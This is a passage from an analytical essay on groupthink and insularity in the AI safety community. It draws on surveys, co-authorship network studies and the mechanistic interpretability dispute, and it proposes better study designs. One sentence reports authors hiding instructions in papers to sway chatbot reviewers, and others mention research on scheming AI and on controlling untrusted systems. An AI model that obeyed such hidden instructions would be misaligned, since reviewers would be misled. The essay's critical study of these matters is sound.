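Hiring trusted acquaintances saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to investigate a stranger from the internet. A small organisation can lose months by hiring the wrong person, and a friend's recommendation contains information that a CV does not. But relying on acquaintances makes it harder for capable strangers to get in, and they are the people most likely to question what everyone else takes for granted.

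Friends also show one another unfinished work. A researcher may send a half-formed argument to a friend who will point out its flaws kindly, but would never send it to a rival. This is particularly useful when AI companies restrict what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, and mostly commented on how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Friends can supply some of the criticism that this review leaves out, within the limits of what employees may disclose. But this mainly helps people already in the circle. Outsiders see the finished paper and may never learn which parts the researchers were unsure about.

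Experiments partly support the view that closeness makes people more candid. Leana's cohesive teams held back less information than the others, as the previous section described. Cohesive groups also reported less self-censorship in the study by Turner and colleagues and in Moorhead and Montanari's study of business students. Moorhead and Montanari's cohesive teams considered more alternatives as well, but they discouraged dissent more. Friends might behave the same way, feeling free to suggest almost anything until the group decides, and then finding it disloyal to keep objecting.

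Transformer's strongest argument against close ties is that people in such a small community can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. Shared homes and social lives also make people more likely to make the same errors, since a housemate, a manager and a funder may all have formed their opinion at the same dinner. This can happen even if everyone speaks honestly and no one is afraid to disagree or trying to please.

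A sensible response would be for friends to keep reading each other's drafts but have someone outside the circle decide on grants or sign off on safety evaluations. This would be easier for people than giving up their social lives, and it fits the experiments, in which procedures generally mattered more than cohesion.

### How could researchers measure it?

A questionnaire about groupthink would not be enough. Esser reports that one commercial questionnaire had five questions for each of Janis's eight symptoms, and that answers about the same symptom often barely agreed. Reliability scores for the individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, below the roughly 0.7 that researchers usually look for. Part of the trouble is that such questionnaires include questions about what other group members think or keep to themselves, which respondents cannot know. Esser recommends asking people only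 about their own beliefs and behaviour, and adding up the answers.

A better study would start with a list of staff at AI safety organisations in the Bay Area and London, and a comparison group from university machine learning laboratories. Participants would report in confidence whom they live with, whom they regard as a close friend and whom they rely on for their work. Separate questions would cover commitment to the work and identification with the community. Participants would also say whether they would stay in their job if their friends left it, and whether they would expect to keep those friends if they left it themselves.

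The researchers would then need to see how people behave when candour is awkward. They could set up mock grant panels and give each panellist some facts that the others lack, as Flowers did with her school administrators. One panellist would receive evidence of a serious flaw in an otherwise attractive proposal. Some panels would consist of friends and others of strangers, and the proposal would sometimes carry the name of a well-liked member of the community. The researchers would record whether the flaw came up in discussion. If it came up less often among friends, friendship would be a problem, but if silence went with strong identification rather than friendship, Hogg and Hains would have the better explanation.

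The study would also have to run for several years, because Mullen and Copper found that success and cohesion affect each other. The researchers should keep in touch with people who leave and ask what happened to their friendships and opinions. Privacy might be the hardest part, because in a community this small, a chart of who lives with whom identifies people even without their names. The researchers would have to keep the individual data to themselves and publish only totals. They would also need to come from outside the community, so that members wouldn't have to confide in their friends.

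## How cut off is alignment research from its critics in mainstream machine learning?

Close friendships in a field do less harm if its members also hear regularly from qualified critics outside their circle. For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the obvious critics work in mainstream machine learning, a much larger field centred on university departments, industry laboratories and conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The two groups had little contact until late 2022. They now have much more, but company secrecy has made some of the most important research harder for outsiders to examine.

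### Before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most academics considered alignment a fringe subject, and some thought even less of it. Transformer quotes a forum post by David Krueger, a Montreal professor, on how LessWrong looked to some established researchers. They saw its users endorsing unsupported claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and concluded that the users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident.

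With few openings in universities, the community built its own institutions. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied them in a 2024 paper on the field's "epistemic culture", the way its members produce and judge knowledge. They examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, the activities that recruit people and those that produce knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides on a career reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

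Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare AI safety with other fields. Every discipline teaches newcomers its assumptions, including physics, but physics students also have to satisfy examiners and journal referees they have never met. Someone in alignment could go from a first book to a research job without a sceptic ever assessing their work.

Many mainstream machine learning researchers were, in turn, unfamiliar with alignment research. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who later founded the AI safety non-profit Arkose, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked them about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.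 At some point in the conversation 55 of them called the argument valid, while 40 answered without ever calling it valid. Some sceptics expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, and others expected testing to catch dangerous systems before release.

These figures are rough because Gates did not ask everyone every question, one person did most of the coding, and a researcher who agreed once and later had doubts still counted as agreeing. Even so, the figures suggest that many researchers outside the field were willing to discuss alignment before it became fashionable.

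### After ChatGPT

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, remained a prominent sceptic. After that, critics could no longer dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders to machine learning. The British and American governments set up institutes to test advanced models, and safety became a popular subject in computer science departments. Naomi Saphra of Harvard told Transformer that it was now a "super, super hot topic".

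Some readers who commented on Transformer's article on insularity thought it described the field as it used to be. One called most of the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes had stopped recruiting mainly among rationalists and effective altruists. Another pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had held a conference for academics and offered £15 million in research grants, and had received enough good proposals to spend about twice that. The same reader said most of the researchers trained by MATS now publish at a main conference. The comments came with little evidence, but one could check the last claim against publication records.

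### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment researchers can publish in several places, which differ in how much outside criticism they bring.

| Channel | Who decides what appears | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Users, subject to moderation | Quick public comments, mostly from people in or near the community |
| AI Alignment Forum | A smaller group of approved members | Expert comments, mostly from fellow members |
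| arXiv, a public archive of papers | Moderators, who check that a submission looks like research | No peer review, but a wide academic readership |
| Company blogs and reports | The company | None required, and outsiders may lack the access to repeat the work |
| Machine learning conferences | Peer reviewers | Review by people who may not share the community's views, but slow and uneven |

The Alignment Forum has the most restrictive membership rule. According to Transformer, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. The rule keeps out a lot of bad posts, but it also means a professor with a strong objection must either earn the trust of the people they are criticizing or post the objection on LessWrong, where those people may not see it.

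Many alignment researchers avoided conferences, although conferences would have brought them into contact with more strangers. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described several conversations in which he urged people outside academia to submit their work. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he replied that strangers might have useful expertise, they said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and then that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger said he did not mean safety researchers in universities or at the companies building large models.

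Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing works like a moat. Anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to the people already in it, and nobody with more skill turns up to show that their work is wrong or obsolete. He did not accuse anyone of planning this. Commenters found the idea unconvincing, and one pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. That is a fair point about access, but it doesn't address the harder problem of getting experts to look at the forum.

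A better objection was that preparing work for conferences takes time away from research. One commenter, a full-time alignment researcher, estimated that it would cut some people's research output by half or more. The same commenter had contacted neuroscientists directly and sometimes found that only referees and close collaborators had read the neuroscientists' papers in detail. Another commenter, who wrote for both forums and journals, replied that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work was half-finished or repeated something they had never heard of.

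Peer review in machine learning is far from ideal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to review papers, which he compared to three years in other fields. Some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews, so often that ICML's ethics rules condemn the practice. ICML has also had to ban authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots.

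These failings make conference review a poor guarantee of quality. But to avoid groupthink, having an outside reviewer matters more than having a thorough one. Even a careless referee from another field may ask why the researchers left out an obvious comparison, while a careful friend might not notice the omission because nobody in their circle makes that comparison.

### What do machine learning researchers think now?

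The best-known survey of machine learning researchers on AI risk comes from AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

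Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey it covered was biased towards an alarmist view. The newest large survey gives a less alarming impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers, which they believe is the largest number so far. They asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI instead of asking for a probability. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

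O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as having special knowledge of the future. But the two surveys are compatible, since someone can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2026 survey shows what researchers are concerned about, but provides little evidence of how many of them reject the case for catastrophic risk.

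Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited to this survey took part, and their answers, from June and July 2024, may be dated given how fast AI changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of its own survey in 2024, whose results would allow a closer comparison.

More recent forecasts come from a smaller panel of AI experts, who are not all machine learning researchers. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly before 2030, and 2% if it advances slowly.

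Mainstream machine learning researchers are divided over the danger from AI. An alignment researcher who wants informed criticism can find plenty who take the danger seriously but think it much less likely than alignment researchers do, or who expect ordinary engineering to deal with it. They may be more useful critics than those who reject the whole subject, because they can dispute particular steps in the argument that AI is dangerous.

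### Meeting critics and being moved by them

A group can be cut off from its critics because its members never meet them, or because they meet them often without seriously considering their objections. Joint conferences help with the first problem but may do nothing for the second, which is also much harder to detect because someone who has thought carefully about an objection and rejected it looks much like someone who never considered it. Asking whether they can state the objection in terms the critic would accept, and whether they can name anything they changed after hearing it, helps to tell the two apart.

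People inside the field have complained of both problems. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. Eight of them thought the movement was too insular. Two wanted more contact with academia, which would bring more peer review, and two complained that jargon such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of disaster) put newcomers off.

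Others thought the community knew about its critics but did not value them. Two said safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people in AI ethics, who study harms such as racism, sexism and the concentration of power, because they considered extinction infinitely more important. Two more, including Gillian Hadfield, said the community's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Hadfield thought many safety researchers misunderstood human values because they did not consult social scientists. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did.

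Eight of the 17 people McLean interviewed raised the complaint, but the other nine may have agreed with it or never discussed it, so the count doesn't show how opinion was divided. He chose the interviewees partly for their varied opinions and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it. Still, the interviews show that senior people in the field were willing to call it insular in public and under their own names, which is some evidence against a strong taboo on saying so.

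*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. The survey can't show that learning the ideas would change a sceptic's mind, because people who find an argument convincing are also more likely to go on to learn its vocabulary. In the Arkose interviews, having heard of alignment made only a modest difference to whether people accepted the argument for it. If safety researchers assume that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, they have an easy excuse for not listening to them.

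When Gates followed up with the interviewees five or six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up did not measure whether their objections had changed any minds in AI safety, which would be just as useful to know. Contact of this kind can spread a community's views without testing them much.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

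Mechanistic interpretability, one of the most popular kinds of alignment research, tries to explain how a neural network produces its answers by studying its internal parts. In a well-documented dispute, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, complained that much of this research repeated work they had already done.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the history from the NLP side, though they took comments from leading figures on the other side. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the insides of language models by 2016, and by 2018 they had a popular annual workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from the usual method, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a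 model's answer. His approach was new for image models, but in 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which NLP researchers were already studying in much the same way.

Many of Olah's followers came from outside NLP and were often motivated by fear that AI might destroy humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing, in case the results helped companies build more powerful AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, while its members may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

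Complaints started when the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvented probing, a technique in which a small model is trained to read information out of a larger one. Another example is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

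NLP researchers had learned from their own mistakes that probes can mislead. Without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model. Someone who didn't know that literature could not only fail to credit it but also easily repeat the mistake, announcing that a model "knew" something when the probe had mostly learned the task itself.

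The newcomers had good answers to some of this criticism. Some of their work was new. They had shown how pairs of components in a language model work together to continue a repeated pattern, whereas earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this excited NLP researchers too, and that the newcomers brought energy, students and money to the subject. The main NLP conferences also had a preprint policy, since dropped, that discouraged submissions. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, however, Nanda conceded that his community had made more effort with general machine learning conferences than with the specialised NLP venues where people worked on the same problems.

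Since then the two groups have moved closer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately defines the field to include the earlier NLP work. A LessWrong guide for newcomers, *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, explains that the term now covers almost any method that looks inside a model. One commenter there wishes everyone entering the field would read Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper. But a shared name is weaker evidence of closeness than shared methods, and some NLP researchers adopted the label partly because students and funders liked it. A better test would be whether new papers use the controls NLP researchers had already developed.

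In this case the problem was mostly lack of contact. Once the critics had a chance to speak, a leading figure on the other side admitted part of the fault fairly quickly. But this was an easy case, because citing an older paper didn't require anyone to give up their reason for joining the field. It is much weaker evidence of how the community would respond to a strong argument that the danger from AI is small.

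### Is company secrecy now the bigger problem?

Alignment researchers kept some of their work secret before the companies did. MIRI withheld some of its research for fear of helping developers build more capable AI. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that the secrecy was a sign the results were not very good, because they had received little feedback from people with other perspectives and because researchers with impressive results are tempted to share them.

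Company secrecy affects far more of the field. Transformer reports that from around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish, as they began to sell products and compete harder. A former OpenAI employee said the review process also affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Some safety researchers also have contracts that limit what they can say about an employer, in a few cases for life.

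Forum culture is a milder obstacle to critics than companies' control over their research and models. A sceptic who dislikes an argument on LessWrong can read it, comment on it and publish a rebuttal elsewhere. Outsiders cannot rebut a company's experiment if they don't know about it, and they may be unable to check even a published result if it depends on a model they cannot use. Companies have begun to share more informal work. A reader of Transformer welcomed OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in starting an alignment blog, but each company still chooses what to publish on its blog.

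The two kinds of insulation may also produce opposite errors. A forum of worried people may be too slow to challenge claims that AI is dangerous, while a company's reviewers may hold back findings that make its products look dangerous. Outsiders can't rely on these errors to cancel out, because they can't know how large either one is.

Company secrecy now probably insulates research on the newest models from critics more than any unwillingness to listen does. Arguments about whether future AI will be dangerous depend less on secret data, so the community's willingness to listen matters more there. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views may become harder to hear as companies take over more of the field, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A safety researcher at a large AI company may have many expert colleagues to argue with, and they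 can catch a mistake in an experiment. But they are not outsiders in Janis's sense, because they work under the same publication rules and have a similar interest in the company's success.

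## What do publication and co-authorship data show about insularity?

Publication records show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers write together much less than chance would predict, and that safety papers have become common at the main machine learning conferences. These records cover thousands of researchers, including those who don't want to talk about insularity. Interviews and public disputes are weak evidence about a whole field because the people who speak up may not be typical. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the core of the AI safety community is cut off from mainstream machine learning.

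### How to read a co-authorship network

A co-authorship network is a map in which each point is a researcher and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, but Ana and Chen have never written a paper together. The shortest path from Ana to Chen is two "hops" long, and Ben is the broker between them. If most paths between two groups run through a few brokers, the groups could lose touch when those people retire or change fields.

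Homophily is the tendency of links to join people in the same category, and the usual measure is the share of links that do so. That share means little without knowing the size of each category. In a department of 90 chemists and 10 physicists, people who picked partners at random would still pick someone from their own subject about 82% of the time, because most of the department are chemists.

Researchers therefore compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version that shows what chance would produce. One kind keeps every link but shuffles labels such as "chemist" and "physicist" among the people. Another keeps each person's number of collaborators but randomises who those collaborators are. Only the difference between the real network and the randomised ones is evidence that the groups keep apart.

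Even an accurate co-authorship network leaves out most criticism, because people rarely write papers with those whose work they think is wrong, and a referee who finds a fatal flaw in a paper does not become its co-author. Two groups could argue productively for years without writing a paper together.

### How separate are safety and ethics research?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the links between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their author network includes the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

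Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Based on their keywords, 27% of authors had written only about safety, 22% only about ethics and 51% about both. If these three groups chose co-authors at random, about 38% of collaborations would fall within a group (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²), less than half the observed share.

But 38% is probably the wrong comparison. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, which can happen if the calculation used only these two groups. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 would then be between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers, and 17 between one of each, so 83 would be within a group. The 17 mixed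 collaborations count once in the overall total but are included in both fields' totals, so the within-field share is 47 out of 64 for safety and 36 out of 53 for ethics.

With two groups of these sizes, random mixing would put about 51% of collaborations within a group, not 38%. The separation is still large, because 17% of collaborations were mixed, about a third of the 49% expected by chance.

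Some of this separation comes from the way the study labelled people. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together pushes two people towards the same label. Someone who has written only about safety cannot have a co-author who has written only about ethics, because their joint paper would count towards both records. The 17 mixed collaborations must therefore involve people who have published on both subjects, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably labelled by the subject they wrote about more. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, since it removes the automatic similarity along with any real preference. A fairer test would classify each person by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

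For the same reason, it is misleading to say, as Roytburg and Miller do, that four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one field. Half of the authors in the network had a mixed record. That figure is also flawed, because "transparency" was on the ethics list and "AI transparency" on the safety list, so a single paper could count as mixed because of one word.

The study also lacks a comparison with other neighbouring fields. Computer vision and translation researchers probably write together less than chance would predict too, and few people would call either group insular. Homophily also can't show which group is avoiding the other. The network would look the same whether safety researchers ignore ethics researchers or ethics researchers avoid safety researchers.

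AI safety and AI ethics research differ in what they study and in what they accept as evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. They found that 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this contrast follows from their definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics.

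Definitions explain less of the difference in methods. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a test, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1% of safety papers and 11% of ethics papers. An ethics researcher reviewing a safety paper might well ask how the system affected the people who used it, while another safety researcher might not think to ask. If the two groups rarely meet, safety researchers miss that kind of criticism.

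AI ethics and AI safety research seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the wording of 1,770 ethics papers with that of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of organisations such as Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. The wording has grown more similar over the years, mainly because the safety papers have changed. The researchers caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. People can also use similar words without reading one another's work, as the dispute over mechanistic interpretability showed.

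### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between safety and ethics as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the researchers shuffled the labels, however, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths between two random groups. A few prolific people are central to the whole network and would be the main links between groups however it was divided, so only about five percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics.

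The network depends on its central people more than the number of collaborators each person has would explain. When the researchers kept those numbers the same but randomised who worked with whom, the top 1% carried only 38.3% of the paths. This reflects how people in the network collaborate in general, and it is little evidence for or against a split between two camps.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors, and they argue that the real network breaks down far faster than the random ones. But after they removed 100 people, the share of paths through the top 1% of authors fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of random network, probably because the entire top 1% had been removed. After they removed 200 people, the share of paths through the top 5% had dropped less in the real network (37 points) than in the networks with shuffled labels (39 points) or randomised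 collaborators (59 points).

Safety and ethics researchers are also further apart in the co-authorship network than chance would predict, though the difference is much smaller than for direct collaboration. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field could reach each other, about a fifth lower than the 21.5% with shuffled labels. An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper gives the figures within each field.

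| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, because ethics researchers are more scattered and some are connected to one another through safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field is small enough to be due to chance. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together, but many have collaborators, or collaborators of collaborators, in common, so the two communities do not appear to be sealed off from each other.

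### Has safety research joined the mainstream?

Ethics researchers are only some of the critics who matter here. The larger question is whether AI safety researchers are in touch with the rest of machine learning, and the growth of safety research at the main conferences seems encouraging. Silva and Oduro found that safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

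They also report that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing. This is weak evidence of openness, because the other three conferences in the sample were about ethics and published only 2.5% of all the papers. A safety paper was therefore about as likely to appear at a mainstream conference as any other paper in the study. Work that researchers posted on a forum or a company website, and never sent to a conference, could not lower the figure because the sample included only conference papers.

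The growth is real, but it has two possible explanations. Members of the community may have started sending their work to conferences, where strangers review it, which would expose the core to outside criticism. Or people who never belonged to the community may have taken up its topics, perhaps because chatbots made those topics interesting and fundable. That would create many new potential critics, but the core could still ignore them.

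The topics suggest that much of the growth is of the second kind. Silva and Oduro call their definition of safety narrow because it leaves out general work on reliability, but it is still much broader than the concerns that set the core apart. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, and training models to behave as intended together made up 72% of the safety papers. Many researchers work on these subjects with no particular view about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with AI systems that scheme, ways of controlling systems that can't be trusted, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons.

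Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave, has been a speciality of MIRI and the people around it, and was the early community's most distinctive research. Its share of safety papers at these conferences fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers barely grew, from about six to about eight, while the number of other safety papers multiplied.

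Whether safety research looks mainstream depends heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and put only 27.3% of them in their own safety category. They put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The "safety researchers" in the co-authorship network therefore include many ordinary machine learning researchers, such as those who study why image classifiers fail on blurry photographs. A study cannot use that group to measure how far the safety community is from mainstream machine learning, because much of the group already belongs to the mainstream.

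The same issue affects the most thorough review of the subject, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases in November 2023 and followed up the references of influential papers. They selected 383 works and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning errors that arise when data are messy or unusual. The smallest included the theoretical papers on superintelligence and on agents that resist correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as aviation safety, and that it should welcome people who don't share the worry about extinction.

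The review is good evidence that a researcher can work on making AI safe without joining any particular movement, but weaker evidence about the movement itself. One of its three main search terms was "robust" and its variants, which was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which it acknowledges are central to some of the communities involved. Omitting the core's main forums will make the field look less insular than the core may be.

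Citation counts have a similar limitation. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, researchers published about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI research. These articles averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But the averages don't show whether the citations come from across machine learning or repeatedly from the same small circle.

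### Closer looks at the core

One co-authorship study, *What Holds AI Safety Together*, started from the papers that people in the community regard as important. Anna Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in social science, compiled 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They began with landmark papers, searched forums and social media for more, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

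More than 95% of these authors belonged to a single connected network. Universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower for centrality. Thieser and a colleague interpret this as a sign that the companies collaborate less with others. People who had worked at more than one institution made up under 10% of the authors but over 60% of the most important brokers. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career.

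The study also measured how strongly institutions preferred partners of their own type, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (only partners of their own type). The result was 0.087, close to no preference. On the same scale, the split between safety and ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's data is roughly 0.66. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes institutions and the second describes people. But it fits a field in which a university, a company and a non-profit readily collaborate as long as they work on the same subject.

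That kind of mixing does not protect against groupthink, because researchers at three different institutions may have the same training, funders and friends. The map also contains only safety papers, so it cannot show whether the core is separate from outsiders. Safety researchers could form one well-connected network even if they never spoke to anyone outside the field.

The results also depend on which papers were selected. Commenters on the study thought 200 papers were far too few, and one pointed out that MATS, the training programme, had contributed to about 185 alone. The same commenter said such programmes draw their mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. Thieser and the colleague added that people on these programmes might list their graduate school as their affiliation, which would have the same effect. They agreed to look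 into this and planned to repeat the analysis with more papers.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), an older study, used a map of science that groups papers by how they cite one another. Citations come closer to showing who reads whom. Toner and Acharya found eight clusters with a substantial amount of safety research, containing 15,197 papers in all. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Another cluster, which they kept separate, dealt with the risks and future of AI in less technical terms.

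The method separates every topic that has its own literature, so the separate cluster is not necessarily an isolated core. Toner and Acharya studied how safety topics were emerging within machine learning. They did not ask which authors belonged to the AI safety community, and their data predate ChatGPT.

### What would a better study measure?

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) says Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side, but Roytburg and Miller counted co-authored papers, not citations. The mistake matters because the 2026 paper uses this finding to recommend that conferences recruit separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Roytburg and Miller themselves recommend mixed review panels. Mixed panels are the better choice for a field worried about groupthink, since separate reviewers would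 make it easier for each specialty to approve its own work.

Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they considered them a noisy sign of influence, whereas joint papers show that people have worked together. Thieser explained that in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints, it is hard to weigh a new paper's citations against an old one's, and that a citation may be praise or criticism. These are good reasons for studying collaboration through joint papers. But insulation in Janis's sense depends on whether outsiders' objections reach the group, and a critical citation is one of the few public traces that an objection leaves.

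The missing study would track citations in both directions between the core and the rest of machine learning. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) used a similar method to find out how much interpretability research influences other work on language processing. It collected the papers from two leading conferences, everything they cited and everything that cited them, for a total of 185,384 papers. It then used a classifier to sort them by subject. The same approach would work here if researchers also sorted authors by whether they belong to the core.

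Researchers measuring insularity would first have to decide who belongs to the core, using staff lists and training programme records for each year, before looking at any citations. They would then collect those people's conference papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. The posts would take the most work, since their writers tend to link to sources in the text instead of listing references. Leaving out the posts would repeat the main fault of the existing studies.

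The result would depend heavily on the null model, because the core is small. Suppose the core writes 2% of all machine learning papers. If people cited at random, 98% of its references would go to outsiders. A core that gave outsiders 70% of its references would therefore be citing itself fifteen times as often as chance predicts. Some of that is normal, since specialists cite other specialists. The researchers should therefore shuffle membership only among papers on the same topic from the same year, and leave out people's citations of their own work. They could then test, for example, whether core researchers who write about interpretability cite outside work on interpretability as often as outsiders do.

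If outsiders rarely cited the core, the core might be obscure or mainstream researchers might be ignoring it, but neither is a condition for groupthink. It would be more worrying if the core rarely cited relevant outside work, especially if outsiders were citing and criticising the core. Yearly figures would show whether these citation patterns changed after 2022, when contact between the two groups increased.

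Finally, someone would have to read a sample of the citations, because a paper can cite a critic without answering the criticism. They could pick out the best-argued objections from mainstream researchers and check whether anyone in the core had replied, and whether later work changed as a result. They should do the same for a comparable specialty elsewhere in machine learning, because most researchers in any field leave some good objections unanswered.

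## Do a few funders and leaders set the field's direction?

Janis warned about committee leaders who announce a preference early. AI safety has no single leader, but some people in the field can make one line of research much easier to pursue than another, and they often say in advance which one they favour.

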